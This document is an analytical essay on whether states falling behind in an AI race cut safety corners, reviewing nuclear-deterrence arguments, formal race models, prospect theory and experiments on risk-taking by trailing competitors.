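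A trailing state has a reason to wait. It gains a week, without taking any risk, for every week the leading state stops, and a serious accident could stop the leading state for much longer. If the trailing state rushes and has an accident of its own, it gives this advantage to its rival.

### Whether losing would be final

How bad it would be to lose the race depends largely on whether the first state to build superintelligence could disarm everyone else. Fearon thinks this is very unlikely if the losing state has nuclear weapons.

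Fearon argues that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. For a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores, and destroy them all at about the same time. With an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, the attacker would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so he doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also make the task harder with decoys.

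He thinks a perfect defence would be no easier. The losing state could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or bring weapons close to enemy cities by sea. It could smuggle small bombs into the country in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. It could also protect its weapons from hacking by keeping their control systems off outside networks.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little economic and military superiority helps against a nuclear state. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, where the result depends on who is willing to risk more, rather than a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. China has far more people and money than North Korea, so it could come second in AI and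 still be safe from conquest. But it might lose a struggle over something less vital to it, or grow poorer relative to its rival.

Rendall and colleagues think Fearon dismisses the danger too easily. Other analysts worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile shield. Rendall and colleagues compare humans trying to predict what a superintelligent system could do with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon objects that if AI might do anything at all, governments cannot plan sensibly against it. He adds that racing for such godlike powers would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with them. He admits that a system able to control people's minds would be an exception to his argument, and that he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own behalf.

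Fearon's argument is strongest against conquest by a human rival, which is what a losing leader is supposed to fear. But a government could be tempted to gamble without being sure that he is wrong. Suppose it sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival's lead would be decisive and an 80 per cent chance that defeat would be tolerable. If it scores how bad defeat would be at 0.7 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, the weighted average is 0.22, and for a 20-point gain it would accept an added risk of up to 5.6 per cent. If it fully accepted Fearon's argument, its limit would be only 2.2 per cent.

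Leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter more than its actual capabilities, as Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A government could act out of fear that a rival is close to achieving a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

A lead may also be temporary. According to Abiri, the difference in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. If leads shrink that fast, a trailing state can often catch up without gambling, and if it gambles and wins, it may not stay ahead for long. But when both sides are close to full marks, a small difference in test scores can hide a larger difference in ability. Past leads are also a poor guide to what would happen if the leading state's AI began to improve itself much faster than anyone else's.

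### What the two governments say and do

China trails on almost every measure, yet Rendall and colleagues find that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which may benefit from looser rules.

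The evidence is mostly public, so it can't rule out a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

Official language in the United States is much more competitive. In a memorandum dated 9 January, the US Department of War (2026) tells the armed forces that "speed wins". Müller quotes its sentence weighing slow progress against "imperfect alignment". That sentence begins "We must accept that", so it is an order to take a certain attitude to risk. The memo does not define "imperfect alignment". The phrase more likely refers to misaligned AI, but it could refer to military offices that have not agreed on a common plan, because the passage is about how quickly the armed forces adopt new technology.

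The practical instructions are clearer. The department wants to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate where they slow things down, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It tells officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". The US Department of the Navy has announced a strategy that would "push risk determinations to the lowest level", leaving more of these decisions to junior officials.

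This is a good example of a government cutting back its own checks to move faster, but it falls well short of accepting a risk of human extinction. The 30-day target covers models that companies have already released to the public, usually after some testing. The department would mainly have less time to find out how those models behave in military use.

American policy has not been consistently competitive either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Axios reported that in late September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

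### Fear of falling behind

The Department of War believed it was ahead when it wrote its memo, and told the armed forces to "build on" their lead. Trump likewise insisted in September 2026 that the United States was "leading China, and all others". A government that believes it is ahead is not gambling for resurrection when it cuts back its safety checks.

A state that is not behind may still be afraid of losing later. Under the decision rule, that fear can justify as much added risk as being behind, if skipping the checks improves the chance of winning by the same amount. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it in many countries. In 2025, Congress considered banning US states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that America would lose to China without the ban. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined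 to overtake the United States by 2030.

A lead can also be a reason to slow down. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race partly so that it could later "cash in" some of its lead and spend the time on safety. An American lead of eight months would allow several months of extra vetting before China caught up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current administration would use a lead this way, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

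If the leading state spends none of its lead on safety, it becomes harder to catch, so a trailing state gains less by rushing. But the leading state's system also becomes more dangerous, which, as in Tan's model, weakens the trailing state's reason to hold back.

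## How far behind a state must be before it cuts corners

The decision rule suggests that a state is most tempted to cut corners when it is behind but still close enough to catch its rival. Several researchers who have built formal models of risky technology races disagree about when the danger is greatest.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, pay the closest attention to the state that is behind. They model two states competing to be first to use a technology that would bring a lasting strategic advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3, and each round it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. The states can see each other's level, and they then decide at the same time whether to use the technology and how capable a version to use.

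A state can use any version of the technology up to its own level of knowledge. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but a version at the limit of the state's knowledge is also more likely to cause a catastrophe, because the state's engineers understand it least. A state at level 1 has only one version, so it must take the higher risk or wait. A state at level 2 can choose between its best version and a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without danger.

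Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a catastrophe −1. As in the simple decision rule, e measures how bad defeat is. Stafford and colleagues assume e is less than 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a catastrophe. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, and the race then continues.

### One round for the trailing state

Suppose the trailing state is at level 1 and the leading state is at level 2. In one of the paper's examples, e is 0.3 and each state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level after each round. If the trailing state uses its system, it has an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a 32 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of neither. The leading state uses its weaker version, which has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a 45 per cent chance of winning. When both states use equally capable versions, a coin toss decides who goes first,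 and the other state gets a turn only if the first attempt fails without causing a catastrophe.

| Result of the round | If the trailing state waits | If it uses its system |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing state wins | 0% | 24% |
| Leading state wins | 45% | 34% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 17% |
| The race continues | 50% | 25% |

Using the system gives the trailing state a one-in-four chance of winning at once, but more than triples the risk of catastrophe. It also halves the chance of reaching another round, in which the trailing state might have learned enough to catch up. With later rounds included, waiting is worth −0.350 and using the system −0.356, so the trailing state narrowly prefers to wait.

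If e were 0.6 and everything else, including the odds, stayed the same, waiting would be worth −0.606 and using the system −0.518, so the trailing state would cut corners. A state that dreads defeat places less value on the 50 per cent chance that the race continues, because it will probably lose later.

### When catching up makes the race safer

The paper's central result is that the race becomes safer when the trailing state catches up, if that state dreads defeat and its system has a reasonable chance of working. At level 2 the state can use the same capability as before but understands it better, so it no longer has to choose between a dangerous attempt and near-certain defeat.

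The difference can be very large. In another of the paper's examples, a trailing state's attempt has an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each state has only a 1 per cent chance per round of learning anything new. Suppose the attempt has a 3 per cent chance of winning. The leading state, using the same capability with better knowledge, has a 13 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

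At e = 0.9, the trailing state keeps trying, and the race has about a 41 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the trailing state catches up before either state has won, both use the safer version and the chance falls to about 7 per cent. At e = 0.5, the trailing state waits, and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 7 per cent whether or not it catches up.

Each attempt by the trailing state is more than three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to win, and the limits Stafford and colleagues place on their numbers keep the chance of winning below 4 per cent in this example. The state goes ahead only because it considers defeat nearly as bad as catastrophe and expects to be defeated soon.

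Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the cost of defeat multiplied by the effectiveness of the trailing state's technology determines when the race is most dangerous. Effectiveness is the chance that an attempt ends the race, either in victory or in catastrophe. If the product is above a certain threshold, the race is more dangerous while one state is behind. Below the threshold, the trailing state waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up because both states are then willing to use the technology. If the product is very low, neither state uses the technology until it is completely safe. In the example, where effectiveness is 14 per cent, that happens when e is below about 0.14.

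A state with weaker technology may therefore still cut corners if it fears defeat more. But no amount of fear will make it do so if its technology is too weak, and a state that doesn't much mind losing won't cut corners however good its technology is.

The proof covers cases where the weaker version is quite safe, the best version is moderately dangerous, and knowledge grows very slowly or very fast. The researchers' calculations suggest the result holds more widely.

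In the basic model, the trailing state is always exactly one level behind, and being "far behind" means that its technology is less likely to work. The theory therefore does not give a number of months at which a state starts to cut corners. A government four months behind could be tempted to gamble with a hacking system but not with one that designs weapons, because factories would still have to build the weapons.

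### How safer technology can increase the danger

Making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can make states more willing to use it. Researchers call this risk compensation. People take more risks when a precaution makes each risk smaller, as a driver might go faster after fitting better brakes.

In the example with e at 0.3, the states' choices depend on how likely a state's best version is to cause a catastrophe. Above about 20 per cent, neither state uses the technology while one is behind, and both use only the weaker version if they draw level. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the trailing state still waits, but the leading state uses its weaker version, and both would use their best versions if they drew level. Below about 17 per cent, both states use their best versions at every stage.

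| Risk from each use of a state's best version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Wait; use the weaker version if level | 4% |
| 18% | Trailing state waits; leading state uses its weaker version | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their best version | 17% |

If engineers cut the risk of each use from 22 to 16 per cent, the risk of catastrophe over the whole race would more than quadruple. Further cuts would lower the race's risk, because the states are already using their best versions and can't become more reckless. But even at 5 per cent per use, the lowest the example allows, the race would end in catastrophe about 5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than when the technology was dangerous enough to frighten both states.

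At the first threshold, the leading state becomes willing to wait because it expects the race to be less dangerous if the rival draws level. Its own weaker version is just as dangerous as before. At 18 per cent, a tie would lead both states to use their best versions, so the leading state tries to win before that can happen.

Risk compensation is less of a problem when the states are more hostile, because they will already use very dangerous technology. Making that technology safer is then more likely to make the race safer. Stafford and colleagues find that greater hostility never lowers the overall risk, while the effect of almost every other factor in their model depends on the circumstances.

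They suggest that fully autonomous weapons could follow this pattern. Major military powers have held back from using them partly for fear of horrific mistakes. If the weapons become more reliable, governments may decide they are safe enough while the danger is still substantial. Vetting an AI system could have a similar effect if it removed only the most obvious faults. But a government that was going to deploy the system anyway would be safer with those faults removed.

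### How far the results can be trusted

The main results also hold if a catastrophe harms only the state that caused it, or if more than two states are racing. In a three-state race, having two states ahead and one behind can be the safest arrangement when hostility is at intermediate levels.

Stafford and colleagues also dropped the assumption that a state eventually masters the technology completely, which allows states to be two levels apart. If the trailing state dreads defeat and its technology is effective, this large gap is more dangerous than a small one or a tie. If either condition fails, the large gap is the safest of the three.

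The paper's estimates of risk are best cases, because when the states could settle into several patterns of behaviour, it reports the one with the lowest chance of catastrophe. Real governments might fail to coordinate on that pattern.

Two of the model's simplifications make a gamble look more attractive than it would probably be. The first is that a failed attempt does the state no harm and it can try again in the next round, whereas a failed cyberattack could reveal the state's methods or provoke retaliation. The second is that both sides know exactly who is ahead. But the model also assumes that using the technology does not help a state learn faster, which makes a gamble look less attractive, because speeding up AI research may be the main benefit of an unvetted AI system.

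The assumption about catching up is even more important. In the model, a state draws level by understanding the technology better, which also makes it safer. A state that caught up by stealing a rival's system or copying its outputs might gain the capability without learning how to control it, which would make the race closer but no safer.

The paper is also still a preliminary draft from November 2022. There seems to be no later version, since *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026, still cites that draft.

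### When the leading state cuts corners

Much of this research starts from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each competitor begins with a certain capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The one with the most capability left wins, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that a competitor can improve its own chances by cutting safety, but that doing so encourages its rivals to cut safety too.

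Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend this model and work out what it implies when each state knows the other's capability. Safety runs from 0 to 1 and is the chance that the winner's system causes no catastrophe. Each unit of safety costs one unit of performance. The two states then choose:

leading state's safety = gap ÷ e

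trailing state's safety = (1 − e) × gap ÷ e

If the gap is larger than e, the leading state can afford complete safety and still win.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and e is 0.5. The trailing state would cut safety until winning with its own system was no better than losing to the rival's. If the leading state chooses a safety of 0.4, letting it win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, to the trailing state, so the trailing state will cut its own safety to 0.2. It then has 0.2 less capability than its rival but gives up 0.2 less of it for safety, so the two perform equally well. The leading state would lose if it chose a safety above 0.4, so it stays just far enough ahead to win, and its system causes a catastrophe 60 per cent of the time.

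A wider gap always makes this race safer, or at least no more dangerous:

| Gap in capability | Risk of catastrophe at e = 0.3 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trailing state is dangerous here even though it never wins or uses its system, because its willingness to cut corners forces the leading state to cut them too. The figures are far too high to serve as forecasts, because the model allows a state to drop safety altogether for a small improvement in performance.

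### When luck can decide the race

The better-performing state does not always win a real research race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore replace certain victory with a contest formula, in which a state's chance of winning is

e^(mk) ÷ (e^(mk) + e^(mr))

where k is the state's own performance, r is its rival's, and the e in this formula is the mathematical constant of about 2.718 rather than the cost of defeat. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 0, each side has an even chance whatever its performance, and when m is very large, the slightest lead guarantees victory.

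Suppose a trailing state is 0.2 behind in performance. It can cut its safety by 0.3, which puts it 0.1 ahead if the rival does nothing.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning before cutting safety | Chance of winning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 52% |
| 5 | 27% | 62% |
| 20 | 2% | 88% |

Cutting safety raises the state's chance of winning by 7 percentage points when luck matters most and by 86 when luck hardly matters. This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous.

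The atomic bomb illustrates the point. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. Scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the Americans to forecast roughly when they could finish, and they spent heavily on the project. However, they were also at war by then, which would have hurried them in any case.

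Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology refines an existing one. AI development may fit that description when companies improve their models step by step, but it would fit it poorly if superintelligence required an idea nobody has had yet.

In a version of the model where the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, each state has less reason to be careful, because its own caution protects it from only part of the danger. If neither state knows its own capability and e is 0.9, giving both systems equal weight cuts the safety each state chooses by up to 45 per cent.

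### What knowing the rival's position does

Knowing how far ahead or behind it is may make a state more careful or more reckless. If each side knows only its own capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that weaker states are less careful. A weak state suspects that it is behind and cuts corners to compensate, while a strong one has less need to. If both capabilities are public, how careful the states are depends on the size of the gap between them.

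The effect is easiest to see when the better performer always wins. If capabilities are spread evenly over a range that starts at zero, a state that knows only its own capability sets its safety level to that capability divided by 1 + e. At e = 0.9, a state with a capability of 1.2 beats any weaker rival, but runs a 37 per cent risk of catastrophe when it does. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.3, it can raise its safety level, and the risk falls to zero. If it learns that the rival's capability is 1.1, it cuts its safety level to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 89 per cent.

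Whether openness helps on average therefore depends on how often the two sides turn out to be close and how decisive a small lead is. In the main example, with e again at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. It is never more dangerous for states to know nothing about capabilities, even their own, than for each to know only its own. A state that doesn't know its own capability has an even chance of being ahead, so it has no particular reason to think it must cut corners.

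The paper gives the United States in the missile race of the 1950s as an example of a state that feared it was behind. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. In 1961 the Americans, who had 40 such missiles, discovered that the Soviets had four.

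This shows how badly a state can misjudge a race, but it is weak evidence that fear of being behind caused the American build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. Building missiles quickly is also different from skipping safety checks, and the paper gives no evidence that the Air Force skipped any.

Openness can also give each side a reason to wait for the other to stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that cannot restart once they stop, a firm loses less by continuing until its rival stops if it can detect the stop sooner. If the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once. Further improvement can restore it.

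### Races in which the side behind adds no danger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the risk of catastrophe depends only on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of the world's progress on safety, so a trailing firm doesn't raise the risk however fast it races. Fudenberg and Koh think this model, like their earlier one, might also apply to the United States and China.

The trailing firm races because it wants to catch up, and because the leading firm is more willing to pause for a rival that is close. If the danger is high enough, and safety research is not too far behind, the leading firm slows down and lets its rival catch up. Both then advance only as fast as safety does. But if the leading firm expects its rival to keep racing after catching up, slowing down makes it safer only for a while. In one example, slowing down would earn the leading firm about 1.5 per cent less over time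 than racing straight away, so it races.

This assumption is reasonable if the trailing state is repeating what the leading state has already done safely, but not if it skips vetting, because its system could then be more dangerous than a more advanced one that was properly tested. The model leaves out the option to skip vetting because it treats progress on safety as the same for everyone.

Some recent models study how much pressure competition creates, without considering how far behind the trailing side is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three identical companies moving from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists. This takes them 18 months if they race and 69 under a common rule, and much of the difference comes from the prize for finishing first. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential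 Risk*, find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Beyond a certain market size, the firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that each would sabotage the other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. The prospect of a sudden military breakthrough or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse, while the accumulated danger of misuse and misaligned AI could give them a reason to cooperate. A trailing state could use sabotage to close the gap by slowing its rival down, without making its own system less safe.

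### Why the models disagree about close races

The disagreement comes mainly from what each model allows the trailing side to do.

| Model | Whose system can cause a catastrophe | Can the side behind win? | What happens when the gap narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, with capabilities public | The winner's | No | Risk rises |
| Stafford and colleagues | Either side's | Yes | Risk falls if the trailing state is very hostile and capable; otherwise it usually rises |
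| Emery-Xu and colleagues, with capabilities public | The winner's, in the basic version | Yes, with luck | Risk generally rises |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The most advanced firm's | There is no finish line | The leading firm is more willing to pause |

In the 2016 model, a wide gap protects everyone because the trailing state cannot win, so nobody uses its unsafe system. Stafford and colleagues allow the trailing state to act at any time and to succeed from behind, so a wide gap can leave it with only its most dangerous option. They also allow both sides to wait for better knowledge, whereas states in the 2016 model choose only once how careful to be.

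A close race also worries the leading state, which might now lose, and reassures the trailing state, which might now win without taking the greatest risk. Whether this makes the race safer depends on which state was the main source of danger. If the United States would be cautious with a large lead and China could do little with an unvetted system, a wide gap would be safer. If China's system could do great damage and its government considered defeat nearly as bad as catastrophe, a narrow gap might be safer, provided China had also learned to control its system.

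Being close in a race has a different effect from sharing discoveries. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, identical companies race hard because any of them could still pull ahead. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could gain a lead, and they would slow to the coordinated pace.

### Adding a political leader to the model

All these models treat each state or firm as a single decision-maker, so they leave out political leaders who would suffer more from defeat than their countries would. The models can therefore explain why a state takes a desperate risk, but not why its leader gambles for resurrection.

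In their section on regime type, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind a catastrophe less than democracies do, because democracies generally take more care to avoid military casualties. If so, races between autocracies are more dangerous, and a democracy is less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

A leader who minds catastrophe less will accept more risk to win, just as he would if he minded defeat more. Suppose victory is worth 1, defeat 0.7 and catastrophe 0, so e is 0.3. If an autocrat values catastrophe at 0.4 instead, his e is 0.5, because defeat is half as bad for him as catastrophe. Under the decision rule, the added risk he would accept for a 20-point gain in the chance of winning rises from 8.6 to 20 per cent.

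But evidence about battlefield casualties may be a poor guide, because an autocrat who can ignore the deaths of soldiers may still care a great deal about a catastrophe that would kill him too. The assumption is also about how rulers feel about catastrophe, while the theory of gambling for resurrection is about what they lose in defeat.

The model by Stafford and colleagues does not include such a leader, but it could. In the earlier race, the trailing state's system has an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The state's e is 0.3, so it would prefer to wait. But its president, who expects to go to prison if he loses, has an e of 0.7 and decides to use the system.

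If the leading state knows this, it should switch from its weaker version to its best one. It can then act first and probably win before the president gets his chance, though it also runs an 18 per cent risk of catastrophe. Switching reduces its expected loss from 0.30 to about 0.20. The overall chance of catastrophe rises from about 9 to 19 per cent, and most of that risk comes from the leading state.

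The president's country also ends up worse off. Its expected loss rises from 0.35 to 0.43, and he has less than a 2 per cent chance of winning in each round, instead of the 24 per cent he would have had if the leading state had not reacted.

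## Experiments on risk-taking by those who fall behind

The race models assume that a state compares odds and outcomes correctly. People may not decide that way when they are losing.

### Prospect theory

The best-known account of how people behave when they are losing is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They asked people to imagine choosing between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and taking an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses more on average (3,200), but 92 per cent chose it. When Kahneman and Tversky offered the same sums as gains, 80 per cent preferred the certain 3,000.

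According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected to have. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which usually makes people cautious. But each further loss hurts a little less than the one before, so someone who already feels he is losing may take a bad bet for a chance to get back to where he started. In 1992, Kahneman and Tversky estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and that doubling a loss makes it feel only about 1.84 times as bad.

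In the earlier example, with e at 0.3 and a gain of 20 points in the chance of winning, the decision rule allowed an added risk of 8.6 per cent. A president who behaves as prospect theory predicts has a different limit, which depends on his reference point. If he has accepted second place, he sees victory as a gain and catastrophe as a loss:

acceptable added risk = 20 × 0.3^0.88 ÷ (2.25 × 0.7^0.88) = about 4.2 per cent

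If he still thinks of first place as rightfully his, he sees both defeat and catastrophe as losses:

acceptable added risk = 20 × 0.3^0.88 ÷ (1 − 0.3^0.88) = about 10.6 per cent

The power of 0.88 makes each further loss or gain count a little less. The odds and the outcomes are the same in both calculations, yet the president will take two and a half times as much risk if he hasn't accepted being second. Even so, 10.6 per cent is not far above the country's limit, and is much less than the 47 per cent a leader who feared prison or death would accept.

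These figures are only an illustration, because Kahneman and Tversky's estimates come from choices about money. The calculation also leaves out their finding that people give small probabilities too much weight. This overweighting could make a slim hope of victory more attractive, but it could also make a small risk of catastrophe more frightening.

Two presidents might both be two years behind a rival and face the same odds, though one inherited the gap and the other took office with a lead and lost it. If both are rational and have the same amount to lose, they will make the same choice, however they fell behind. But prospect theory predicts that the one who lost the lead will take more risk, because he still measures his position against it.

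This would be hard to test on real leaders, since the president who lost the lead would also get the blame. Prorok's finding that leaders responsible for a civil war are less likely to end it has the same ambiguity. A successor may make peace because he does not fear punishment, or because he never expected to win.

### An AI race between pairs of volunteers

An experiment can remove some of this ambiguity by fixing what each player stands to gain or lose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of online volunteers to play companies racing to develop a technology. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

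In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. An Unsafe move also earned 1.4 more points than a Safe one in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

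Unsafe moves also created a risk of a "setback", which would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, a player who won after choosing Unsafe a third of the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it did not harm the rival.

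Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict how often he chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. After the opening round, players in both risk groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time.

The researchers measured attitudes to risk by asking each participant to choose one of six gambles. All six paid out something whatever happened, so they measured only how people take risks over gains. Prospect theory predicts that the same people may behave quite differently when they face a loss.

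The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence that people take more chances when the risk is very low. South Africans made up 69 per cent of that group, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent group. When the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

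### Whether players who were behind took more risks

The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their original predictions failed. Researchers who test many patterns will sometimes find one by chance, so the result needs confirmation from a new experiment.

The study's fullest statistical model estimates how a player's choice depended on both players' last moves and how far apart the players were. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. The coefficient was −0.296 for each step of lead, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. A result at least this strong would turn up about 5 per cent of the time if there were no real relationship. In a version that left out each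 player's first move, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and the p-value rose to 0.113, which is above the cutoff.

The pattern also reverses for players who had just played Unsafe. The table combines the model's coefficients for a player who would have an even chance of choosing Unsafe if the two sides were level:

| Moves in the last round | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step behind | When one step ahead |
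|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 57% | 43% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% | 54% |
| Both played Unsafe | 45% | 55% |

Players who had just played Safe therefore took more risks when they fell behind, while those who had just played Unsafe took slightly fewer. The figures in each row are uncertain, but the difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p = 0.011).

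In a simpler model that ignores this difference, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, partly because players who prefer Unsafe get ahead by choosing it. In the type of model the researchers had preregistered, neither a player's position (p = 0.064) nor the rival's last move (p = 0.057) was statistically significant.

In the fullest model, the rival's last move mattered more than position. A player who had just played Safe, and who would choose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time if the rival had also played Safe, would choose it about 65 per cent of the time if the rival had played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). But this reaction is hard to separate from fear of falling behind, because anyone who plays Safe while the rival plays Unsafe loses half a step.

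Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model in which players follow one of four strategies. Two are to always play Safe and to always play Unsafe. The other two are to open with Safe or with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. The model roughly reproduces how often each group chose Unsafe, although its players ignore the score. The researchers treat copying as a simplified version of reacting to the distance between players. But people who answered Unsafe with Unsafe could have produced much the same results without any fear of losing.

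### What a trailing player had to lose

The rules also gave a trailing player a good reason to choose Unsafe. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the ninth round turns out to be the last. A player is half a step behind because the rival has played Unsafe once, and every other move has been Safe. If the rival plays Safe in this round, a player who also plays Safe loses the race and ends with 8.6 points. A player who chooses Unsafe ties the race and ends with 60 points, but has a 10 per cent chance of losing them all, for an average of 54. If the rival plays Unsafe, the player loses the race either way and cannot suffer a setback.

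A player two steps behind in the last round could not even tie, so an Unsafe move would earn 1.4 extra points at no risk. Players did not know which round would be the last, but the further behind they were, the less likely a reckless move was to hurt them. Anyone who understood the rules might therefore have taken more chances when behind, and the experiment cannot separate this calculation from the effect that prospect theory describes.

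A state that rushes an unvetted AI system lacks this protection. Its system might cause a catastrophe even if the rival wins, and the rival would suffer too. In the experiment, a setback could harm only the player who had it, so players had no reason to worry about harming anyone else.

The players also did not answer to a public. Each kept his own winnings and bore his own losses, so none could put his own interests ahead of his country's. The experiment therefore tests, at most, whether people take more risk when they are behind, not whether they gamble for resurrection.

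A direct test would need a setback that hurt both players. Researchers could also choose at random which players fall behind, so that the players' own earlier choices didn't put them there. Each player could then make decisions for a group, with only some groups able to dismiss a player who lost. If only the players who could be dismissed took bets that were bad for their group, that would be good evidence of gambling for resurrection.

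### Weightlifters and fund managers

Athletes at international championships have much more at stake than £2. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters who competed at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters must announce a weight before attempting it, so the researchers could see how much risk each one meant to take as well as whether the lift succeeded.

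Each lifter has three attempts in each of two styles, and the best successful lift in each style counts towards the final score. A heavier weight adds more to the score but is harder to lift. Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete's choices at different ranks within the same competition, so differences in ability between athletes do not distort the result.

Lifters took more risk as they fell from first place to sixth, and then less as they fell further. Below seventeenth place, they took about as much risk as the leader. A lifter in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kilograms more than he would have in first, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the added risk of failure was small, at about 2 points.

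The pattern fits the decision rule, under which the temptation to gamble is greatest for a competitor who is behind but close enough to catch up. Medals and sponsorship go mainly to the top three, and two of the sharpest changes in risk-taking came where the rewards change most. Lifters in second place announced weights about 0.4 kilograms heavier than those in first, and lifters in fourth announced weights 0.24 kilograms heavier than those in third, the last place that earns a medal.

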